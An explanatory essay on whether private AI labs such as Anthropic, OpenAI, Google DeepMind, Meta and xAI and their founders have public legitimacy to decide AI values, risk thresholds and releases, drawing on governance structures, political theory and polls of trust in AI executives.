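# Public legitimacy of technology founders, experts and private labs making major decisions about advanced AI

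## What legitimacy means, and which decisions AI companies now make

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Five of them recur in debates about who should control the technology: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok. Their founders, executives, major investors and senior researchers (the "technology elites") decide what values an AI system follows, how much risk is acceptable, when a model is released and what people may do with it. These decisions affect many others besides the companies' customers, and the people making them were not elected to do so. Legitimacy, a term that political theorists mostly apply to governments, here concerns whether the people affected think these companies have the right to decide.

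### What the companies decide

AI companies exercise some of this power by writing value documents, which describe how their AI should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains that the company uses the text in training, so its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Two Anthropic employees led the writing, with help from colleagues, outside reviewers and several Claude models. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) points out that no formal democratic oversight shaped this text or its counterparts elsewhere. Companies have sometimes consulted the public about such rules, but they still control the text. A writer in the legal publication Lawfare left open whether outside readers of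 the constitution would ever gain real authority to amend it.

AI companies also make the more technical decision of how much risk is acceptable. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that the company has revised many times, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, meaning two years' progress in one, that automated research plausibly explains. If effective computing scale normally grows ninefold in a year, at the doubled pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

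On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had judged by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and notes that a day earlier Anthropic had said its newest released model did not, by itself, meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the company wrote the test, gathered the evidence and judged the result. It also decided what should follow. Its plans include logging all critical development work and having at least one outside party review its risk reports. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks written by companies served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European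 Union.

AI companies also decide whether to release a model or withhold it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. An essay in Just Security, a forum on law and national security, took the case as a sign that democratic control over frontier AI is inadequate, because the government had declined to regulate the leading labs and now depended on a company with which it was openly at odds. The essay also describes the opposite risk, that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can withdraw the model. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the US government flagged Anthropic models as dangerous and resorted to export controls (Fortune, 2026).

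Companies also limit what customers may do with their models. In *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, Anthropic moved to stop people using Claude to find new ways to break widely used cryptography. Few outsiders would object to that, but a dispute broke out when Anthropic attached conditions, which it called red lines, to contracts with the US military. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the chronology in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

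### Who can overrule whom

At all five companies, employees draft these rules and senior managers approve them. The companies differ in who can overrule the managers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee with the title of Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals create anyway. The board must approve changes to the framework, after consultation with the Trust.

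The Trust has more power over who sits on Anthropic's board than over releases. It can appoint and remove four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its stock market listing that November, shows that the seven co-founders hold one special share through a joint company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the warning to ordinary investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The special share lapses once fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that the founders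 and employees together can overrule the Trust. Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock therefore get a share of the profits but almost no say in how the company is run.

OpenAI's formal rules look stricter. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, a power written into an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025. Day to day, an internal advisory group assesses the risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decisions. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to check, though the committee's chair does not. The events of November 2023, which Stokel-Walker recounts, give some reason to doubt these formal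 powers. OpenAI's board used its undoubted right to dismiss Altman, but four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The present terms may not last either. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) in June that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure hinder a stock market listing.

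The other three companies have no comparable trust or foundation overseeing their managers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of the shareholder votes in 2025 through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta that year, also through such shares. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, which took it over in February 2026. Outside shareholders can sell their shares, complain or sue, but they cannot outvote founders who hold a majority.

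### Founders, experts and companies

"Tech leaders" in a survey question can mean at least three things: wealthy founders, whose power comes from ownership; technical experts, whose claim to decide comes from knowing how the systems work and fail; or companies as institutions, which have boards, procedures and legal duties and continue to exist when particular people leave. A respondent may resent billionaires, respect scientists and have no view about corporate boards. If asked about "AI companies" or "the people developing AI", that respondent has to guess which of the three the pollster means.

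The same person can be a founder, an expert and the head of a private lab. Amodei is a co-founder with a share in the controlling vote, the chief executive, and a scientist who started out as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014 (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A poll that finds distrust of him cannot show whether people object to his wealth, his judgement or his employer. This matters for reform because independent boards might satisfy people who object to founders, but even the best-designed board will not satisfy people who object to private companies deciding at all.

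### Legitimacy, trust and use

Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people affected by a power, that its holder has the right to exercise it. Normative legitimacy is whether the holder actually has that right, a question settled by moral and political argument rather than opinion. The two can differ, since subjects have revered tyrants and voters have scorned fair elections. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) draws the same distinction, but calls perceived legitimacy "sociological". The chapter focuses on normative legitimacy and argues that people affected by AI should be able to influence its regulation, and that concentrated control by powerful states and corporations risks entrenching inequality. Polls could not refute that argument, which is also not evidence of what the public thinks.

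Trust differs from legitimacy. It is the expectation that someone will act competently and in one's interest. Someone can trust a surgeon completely and still deny that the surgeon may operate without consent. Approval is a favourable view of a person, a company or a particular decision. Use of a product may show only that it is convenient or that an employer requires it.

*Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, a Tech Policy Press essay on the military contracts, shows that someone can agree with a company's decision and still object to the company making it. Its author agrees with Anthropic's positions, finds the prospect of AI-assisted domestic surveillance harrowing and calls the government's response "a brazen abuse of power", but argues that in a democracy the people and their elected representatives should set such limits, not a company's boardroom. A poll on whether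 Anthropic had done the right thing would record the author as a supporter and miss this objection.

Researchers who study algorithms also distinguish trust from legitimacy. In *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, Lünich and Kieslich (2022) studied how people judge human and algorithmic allocation of COVID-19 vaccines. They treated trust as a possible influence on perceived legitimacy, not as a measure of it. Pollsters, however, ask about trust or favourability far more often than about the right to decide, so most of the available numbers are only indirect evidence of perceived legitimacy.

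### Three sources of legitimacy

Political scientists commonly distinguish three grounds on which people might accept a decision. Input legitimacy comes from who has a say. Output legitimacy comes from results, and scholars of the European Union relied on it to explain how institutions with a weak link to voters might earn acceptance by solving problems. Throughput legitimacy, a later addition, comes from how fair, open and accountable the decision-making process is.

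Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The input side of legitimacy concerns who took part in that decision. At Anthropic, two executives ordinarily decide, with the board and the Trust behind them. A hospital that runs the flawed software has no part in the decision. Frazier's proposal for value documents is an example of broader input. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

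Throughput legitimacy depends on how the executives reached their decision. Anthropic commits to publishing its risk reports with some redactions, showing the full version to at least 200 employees, and letting staff report policy breaches anonymously. These are real procedural checks, although most operate inside the company. It is less clear whether they make decisions seem more legitimate to outsiders. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, gave people short scenarios in which a firm used an algorithm to make a decision, and varied the decision's importance, its outcome, the data and the safeguards. Common safeguards such as notices and impact statements generally did not make the decisions seem more legitimate. The study tested decisions made by algorithms rather than decisions about releasing them, so the finding applies only loosely here, but it is a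 reason not to assume that paperwork will lead people to accept a decision.

Output legitimacy depends on what the release does. If defenders repair their software before attackers exploit it, people may not mind having had no say. If attacks shut down hospital systems, they may start asking who approved the release. Governments face the same tests, so moving a decision from a company to a state does not automatically make it legitimate in every sense. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, objected to the American export controls of June 2026 on both output and throughput. He told Fortune that taking the models offline would hurt defenders as well as attackers, which is an objection to output, and that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding, which is an objection to throughput.

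*The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance* (Lünich and Starke, 2026) reviews survey research from several countries and finds that perceptions of legitimacy depend on transparency, fairness, accountability, performance and who gains or loses. The first three concern process and the last two concern results; none concerns having a say. Lünich and Starke describe the politicisation of AI as only just beginning, and they list as an open research question how people shift from judging results to judging whether they have a say as an issue becomes politically contested. If such a shift occurs, acceptance based on useful products could weaken even while the products improve. They also warn that superficial public involvement can provoke a backlash, and that the research leans heavily towards Europe and North America.

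Another limit of this literature is that much of it is about whether people accept decisions that AI makes or supports. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, for instance, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) studied how legitimate citizens find human and AI-supported decisions on energy policy. Researchers have less often asked whether people accept that Anthropic or Meta decides what AI will be like.

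### Why perceptions might matter

A company can keep making decisions even if nobody thinks it has the right to, so perceived legitimacy matters in practice only if it changes what people do. People who accept an authority tend to follow its rules without constant policing, so customers might respect usage limits they think a company has the right to set and try to get around others. An arrangement that most people accept might also be more likely to survive an accident, a scandal or a change of government than one they merely tolerate. People who deny a company's right to decide might resist by opposing data centres, voting for restrictions or demanding public control. Frazier argues that opposition could grow into a mass movement if developers ignore the public while a handful of people who seem out of touch steer the technology.

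All of this is a hypothesis that a reasonable person could doubt. Many people live for decades under institutions they think poorly of. They comply out of habit, convenience or lack of an alternative, and they vote on other issues. Opposition to a data centre may have more to do with electricity bills than with who wrote Claude's constitution. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to show that people who deny the companies' right to decide behave differently from people who only dislike the companies or fear the technology, and that the difference is large enough to affect laws, elections or the companies' conduct.

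## The arguments for and against private authority over AI

Whether AI companies are entitled to their power depends a good deal on what they are deciding. A company chooses how warm, blunt or deferential its chatbot is by default. It also chooses whether to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital computers or help a terrorist make a pathogen. An argument that works for one of these choices may fail for the other.

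### The case against

Critics of private authority come at it from several directions, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. AI companies make decisions that bind people outside the company.
2. Those people never authorised the companies to decide for them.
3. They cannot easily escape the effects.
4. They can neither remove the people who decide nor make them reconsider.
5. Nobody has the right to hold power over others on such terms, even if they use it well.

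It follows that the companies have no right to make these decisions, and that good intentions cannot give them one.

The claim about authorisation is the easiest to defend. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal reserve the term "democratic agent" for someone whom others have authorised to decide on their behalf. Voters can do this directly, as when Europeans elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when their governments appoint the European Commission. Neither voters nor governments have authorised OpenAI or Anthropic in this way. The companies' influence comes from their knowledge of AI and their market power, neither of which amounts to a mandate. An unelected organisation can get a mandate, as the International Committee of the Red Cross did when the Geneva Conventions gave it the job of monitoring humanitarian law.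 But states typically delegate such jobs to bodies with a moral mission, not to companies.

Erman and Furendal allow that a company might still be an "agent of democracy", meaning that the way it works strengthens values such as transparency and accountability. Publishing risk reports could count, but the company would still be unauthorised. Erman and Furendal (2024) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that legitimacy requires at least a "democratic minimum", so good outcomes alone are not enough.

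Critics overstate how hard it is for users to leave an AI provider. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access at will, which leaves users with "no exit and no voice". Users who switch do lose the months of conversations and corrections that made the old system useful. But someone who finds a chatbot too flattering can open a competitor's app within a minute, and Stanger's proposed remedy, portable user histories, would remove much of what holds users back. Portable histories would not help a hospital whose software a newly released model can break, because the hospital may never have been a customer.

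Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, focus on the power to make decision-makers reconsider. They want outsiders to be able to challenge a company's view of the public interest, because people disagree about what it requires and the answer changes as new uses appear. For this to work, they say, affected people must be able to organise, the company must not hold all the power, and outsiders need information from independent sources. Consultations run by companies tend to fall short, because the company picks the questions and may leave out whatever would disturb its business. Some people protest outside official channels, as when activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

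Facebook's Oversight Board shows how far a company will go in constraining itself. Facebook set the board up in 2020 as a sort of supreme court for content decisions, and its funding eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025, Stanger recounts, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks such bodies have some value because they can make a company apply its rules less arbitrarily, but they cannot justify the company's authority to write those rules.

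The argument that these facts make private authority illegitimate rests on an idea from republican political theory, that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. Stanger expresses the same idea as "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship." *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to technology companies, which can interfere with what people do and think while those people have no comparable power over the companies.

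The weakest step is the claim that the decisions bind anyone. Erman and Furendal use the principle that people affected by a decision should have an equal say in it. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, likewise argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. But being affected is a very low bar. Popular novels affect millions of people, and hardly anyone thinks novelists need a mandate. If the argument rests instead on imposed risk, it easily covers the release of a model that attackers can use, because the release exposes people to a serious risk they cannot refuse. It hardly covers a chatbot's tone, which may irritate users but forces nothing on them.

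### The case for

Defenders of private authority usually start from ownership. A firm that builds a product with its own money ordinarily decides how it works. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, warns against handing "the ultimate power of initiative" from private enterprise to government. A defender could add that ownership has democratic backing, since elected legislatures wrote property and company law and have mostly chosen not to intervene in AI development.

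This is a good reply for decisions about tone. It is weaker for the dangerous release, because ownership has never included a general right to endanger the neighbours. A factory owner, for example, may not poison the river. A legislature's silence is also not much like the Red Cross's mandate, which names a body and a task. Even an explicit mandate from Congress would come only from American voters, and Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Claude operates in dozens of countries with values that a team in San Francisco chose.

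Another argument for private authority rests on expertise, because the people who build a model know best how it works and fails. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for having thought that detailed AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 might have missed the real dangers. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. However, knowing how large a risk is does not settle whether other people should have to bear it. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will burst, but the people living below it have a claim to help decide what chance is acceptable.

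*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) argues that who should control AI, and how, depends on why one values democracy. Someone who values it only because it tends to produce good decisions could accept expert control if experts reliably decided better. Even then, expert control would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks people are owed an equal say.

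Companies also act faster than governments. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and companies adjust a chatbot's tone too often for a legislature to sensibly keep up. But a legislature can regulate dangerous models without voting on each one. It can write a standard and have an agency apply it, as happens with aircraft, and Amodei reaches the same conclusion.

Competition might check the companies without government involvement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei describes a subtler mechanism he calls a race to the top. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take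 an interest in the practice. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Competition pushes companies to fix a model's tone because the people who dislike it are customers. It is poor at preventing dangerous releases, which can harm many people who aren't customers, and it may make matters worse. If five companies can each build a model that helps attackers and four hold theirs back, the public still faces whatever risk the fifth will accept.

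Fear of government is the hardest of these considerations to answer. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sign of what officials do to firms that resist. Stanger, who also criticizes the companies, is scathing about the executive order of June 2, 2026, under which labs voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The process for choosing those models is classified, and the government will not publish the framework that implements the order. She also likens AI companies to the East India Company, which taxed and judged millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. But that comparison gives reason to doubt government authority too, since the Crown did not give Indians a vote on its rule.

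Abiri answers that private virtue is a poor defence against the state. Anthropic's constitution did not cover its military models, so only a contract and the chief executive's resolve kept the Pentagon from using them without restriction. Abiri wants legislatures, treaties and democratic publics to decide whether AI should pick bombing targets. It also matters that a court, a public institution, ruled against the government in that dispute. The danger of abuse is a good reason to divide power among agencies, courts, legislatures and companies, but a much weaker reason to leave the whole decision with the companies, except perhaps in a country whose courts and legislature no longer restrain anyone.

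### Whether democratic control would impose one set of values

Another worry is that the public would use its control to make everyone's AI the same. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* distinguishes two ideals of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people who disagree about the good life some control over how they are governed, while stopping any group from forcing its vision on the others. Homogenising democracy means finding the values of the good majority and arranging society around them.

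Masley gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the town voted on everything people built, the mosque would probably be rejected. A vote on chatbots could go the same way. If a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest do not care, Masley thinks it obvious that the half who hate it should not be allowed to abolish it. He adds that progressives who want AI to reflect ordinary people's values might dislike the result, citing polling in which more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably. He would prefer communities with different outlooks to have their own powerful models.

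Most advocates of democratic control would accept the point about the mosque. Cohen and Suzor warn against the tyranny of the majority and note that constitutional democracies use entrenched rights to check it. They value public challenge partly because it lets minorities object to what a majority, or an orderly consultation, has overlooked. Private control can also homogenise, because when a few companies supply most of the world's chatbots, their staff's assumptions reach far more people than any town council's. Masley's preferred remedy depends on many communities being able to build or adapt good models, but Erman and Furendal observe that frontier research is so expensive that only multinationals and very well-funded start-ups can do it. Adapting existing models is easier, but communities that do so still depend on the models' suppliers.

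*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) makes five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI: the demand meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it causes injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted it. These objections are persuasive for decisions about an AI assistant's tone. A citizens' panel on how chatty an assistant should be would take up time people could spend on something important. But the duplication objection looks weak for decisions about dangerous releases, at least in the United States, where the federal review that Stanger describes is voluntary.

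Himmelreich concludes, however, that societies should make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. This is compatible with a strong and accountable AI regulator, and is not a defence of the companies. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more broadly. They identify eight plausible-looking arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, but grant that the project may have real drawbacks.

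### Why a dangerous release differs

Users can choose different tones for their AI assistants, so they don't need to agree on one and have little reason to vote on it. But a population shares the risk from an engineered pathogen. Once someone releases a model that could help create one, cautious and reckless people face the same danger, and those who objected can't opt out. A single rule has to apply to everyone, and collective decision-making exists for such situations. Masley agrees. He compares these risks to a neighbour's access to nuclear weapons, and thinks citizens may demand interventions against them that he would reject for ordinary technology.

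Withholding a model is also a decision on other people's behalf. Stanger grants that Anthropic may have acted responsibly in restricting Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 vetted partners, but she objects that one firm made the decision alone, without public deliberation. People outside that group who defend computer systems had no say in whether they would get the model.

The line between the two decisions is not always clear. A tone that reinforced delusions in vulnerable users would be a safety problem, and a default that quietly favoured one political party would concern people who never used the product. Cohen and Suzor expect the right amount of public challenge to vary with the system and its use. Most new models are not dangerous enough to need a public decision. For those that are, an inspector with the legal power to reject them could exercise public control without a referendum.

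### What AI executives say about their own power

Several executives say they should not hold this power alone. In a November 2025 interview, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and called himself "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", according to Fortune (2025). In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported the following February, he said power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident".

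Altman has made similar statements. He wrote in an April 2026 blog post, quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, that it was important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies". The Decoder quoted him that month as wanting OpenAI to be a stakeholder "but not to have all the power". In *Our principles*, dated April 26, Altman (2026) commits OpenAI to ensuring that key decisions about AI come from democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs".

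That commitment appears under the heading "Democratization", beside the goal of giving everyone access to AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, warn against conflating such goals. They distinguish between widening the use of AI, participation in building it, the sharing of its profits and control over its governance. These can conflict. For example, a company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download widens its use but decides alone how much risk everyone else will face.

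The executives disagree about who should be able to overrule them. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a regime modelled on the US aviation regulator. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the authorities could block or reverse a release. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Wall Street's industry-funded self-regulator. Models would eventually need to pass its assessment before release in the United States. Stanger thinks this is far better than improvisation but objects to the industry funding its own overseers. Fortune reported on July 23 that Elon Musk wanted rival labs to review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort.

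By November 30 Amodei was setting out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. On the same day Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their description of the pledge as one "every frontier lab should be willing to make", which makes the labs the parties to the agreement.

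Sceptics see self-interest in these proposals. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, remarks that Amodei conveniently wants the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI lobbied European lawmakers during negotiations on the EU's AI Act. A self-serving motive does not make a proposal wrong, and profit alone would not easily explain wanting a regulator that could reverse Anthropic's releases. But the possibility of self-interest is a reason to judge the proposals by whether they let an outsider overrule a lab. Amodei's June plan does, and Hassabis's might if it had the force of law. Under Musk's, the outsiders would mostly be other AI companies.

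Even executives who tried to give power away have found it difficult. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, spent two years helping to set up an ethics board of nine outsiders at Google. The board had no legal power to block anything. Suleyman recalls in an interview quoted by Masley that it fell apart within a week of its announcement, after a campaign against a conservative member prompted others to resign. He said that people in power naturally don't want outside oversight.

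### What opinion data can settle

Public approval in a poll would not give an AI company the authorisation it lacks. If 90% of people approved of Anthropic's decisions, they would still have no way to dismiss its leaders if they changed their minds, so Erman and Furendal's objection would still apply. Disapproval, even at 90%, would not show that a company has no right to choose its chatbot's tone, just as a town's dislike of a mosque does not show that nobody may build it.

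Surveys can inform some parts of the argument. They can show what risks people would accept and in return for what, which any public body setting a safety threshold ought to know. They can also test Abiri's claims directly, because he writes about perceived legitimacy. He expects people to resist powerful AI systems whose rules lack a recognised public author, however well the systems perform. If people were content with private rule-making as long as the products worked, his prediction would be wrong, but Erman and Furendal's argument would be unaffected.

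## Polls on trust in AI companies and the people who lead them

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, 3% had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none at all. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, so people may have been more anxious than usual. But their general view of AI had barely changed since March, with 53% expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% then.

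For the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers reached 1,397 adults by telephoning randomly chosen numbers. The margin of error was 3.3 points. Many people do not answer calls from strangers, but random dialling at least avoids relying on volunteers who have signed up for online surveys.

In a Pew Research Center survey in November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group in the survey (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). Only 4% had "a great deal" of confidence (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026). Pew's figure may be higher than Quinnipiac's 24% partly because Pew asked about technology company leaders in general, many of whom have nothing to do with advanced AI.

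Anthropic, itself an AI company, commissioned the survey that comes closest to addressing legitimacy. YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025. In that survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026).

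This question is about the power to make decisions, so it captures some of the perceived legitimacy that the other polls miss. But people could answer no because they deny the companies' right to decide or because they expect bad decisions, so the 15% mixes trust with perceived legitimacy. Anthropic also kept people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question in the total, so the other 85% do not necessarily distrust the companies.

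The large sample gives a national margin of error of only 0.6 points, but that figure doesn't account for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. YouGov's data match the population on state, age, gender, education and race, but panel members may still be more comfortable with technology than other people. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, and its report promotes the company's own policy proposals. Still, a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to report that AI companies came last, and a university's telephone poll is consistent with that finding.

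### Nine named executives

In August 2026, CNBC and the research company Generation Lab released a poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. It listed nine technology executives and asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (quoted in Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026). No more than 35% of respondents trusted any one of the nine. The shares below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

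| Executive | Company | Founder or hired | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Hired | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Co-founder | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, owner of xAI | Founder | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Co-founder | 29% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Co-founder | 26–29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Hired | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Co-founder | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | Co-founder | 21% |
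| Alex Karp | Palantir | Co-founder | 19% |

News accounts disagree about how many people distrust Altman. Wilkins reports 69%, which matches TechSpot's figure of 31% trust, and The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports roughly 70%. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* reports about 75%, which would drop him from second place to a tie with Amodei and Pichai. The 69% figure is probably right, because the first three accounts agree and most of Gizmodo's figures are round numbers.

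The poll gives little evidence that young people distrust founders more than salaried managers. Nadella, who rose through Microsoft as an employee, ranks first, but Pichai, who did the same at Google, ranks below Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. The two hired executives average about 30% and the five founders outside Palantir about 28%, a difference too small to establish with a sample of this size. Palantir's leaders rank lowest, but the company's work on deportations and military targeting is a simpler explanation for that than their being founders. Nadella and Pichai are also very rich, so the comparison can't show whether people object to wealth.

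Amodei's low score is harder to interpret. For every executive whose trust and distrust figures both appear in these reports, the two add up to 100%, with no share for "don't know". Respondents who had never heard of Amodei, probably a large group, apparently had to choose between trusting him and not trusting him. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude (59% among those under 30). Amodei, who runs the company that makes Claude, is surely less well known than Claude itself. People who didn't know him could reasonably say they didn't trust him without having judged his conduct.

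Few American adults say they distrust Anthropic when a poll lets them say they have no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from Morning Consult, which asks adults whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. In March and April 2026, 17% trusted Anthropic, 9% distrusted it and 73% had no opinion. In May, Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic came 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the country's most visible brands. These polls covered adults of all ages and asked about the company rather than Amodei, so they do not refute the CNBC result. But they make it risky to assume that the 75% of young people counted as not trusting Anthropic's CEO had all formed an opinion of him.

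Polls about Musk and Zuckerberg mean more because both men are famous. In early 2025, 54% of American adults had an unfavourable view of Musk and two-thirds had one of Zuckerberg (Sakla, 2025). Dislike of an owner sometimes spreads to the product. In answers to open-ended questions that Slingshot Strategies (2026) asked in May, opinions of Grok depended more on how people already felt about Musk than on the chatbot itself. Zuckerberg's unpopularity seems to have affected Meta AI less. In Morning Consult's data, 38% of adults trusted it and 30% distrusted it.

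None of these polls measured whether respondents think such people have too much power, which would be closer to measuring legitimacy than whether they are likeable. Pew did ask this about social media companies, and about seven in ten Americans said they have too much power in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). But 55% said the same of news outlets, so some of this may be a general dislike of anyone with influence. Pew's question was also about companies, so the answers don't distinguish objections to Meta from objections to a billionaire controlling it.

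### Why rankings change with the wording

Anthropic's survey put the federal government slightly ahead of AI companies, but a Morning Consult poll six months later put it well behind them. On May 6, 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whom they could trust to use AI responsibly, and calculated "net trust" by subtracting the share who said an institution could not be trusted from the share who said it could. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, state and local government −22 and the federal government −28. Healthcare providers scored −1, and only friends, family and the respondents themselves had positive scores.

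Opinion of the government may have worsened in between, but the two rankings could also differ without any change in opinion. For example, 20% of people might trust the federal government and 48% distrust it, while 15% trust AI companies and 29% distrust them. The government leads 20 to 15 if a pollster reports only the share who trust each institution, but the companies lead −14 to −28 if the pollster subtracts the share who distrust it. The distrust figures here are invented, but they would reproduce both published results. An institution that many people trust and many others distrust does well when only trust is counted and badly when distrust is subtracted.

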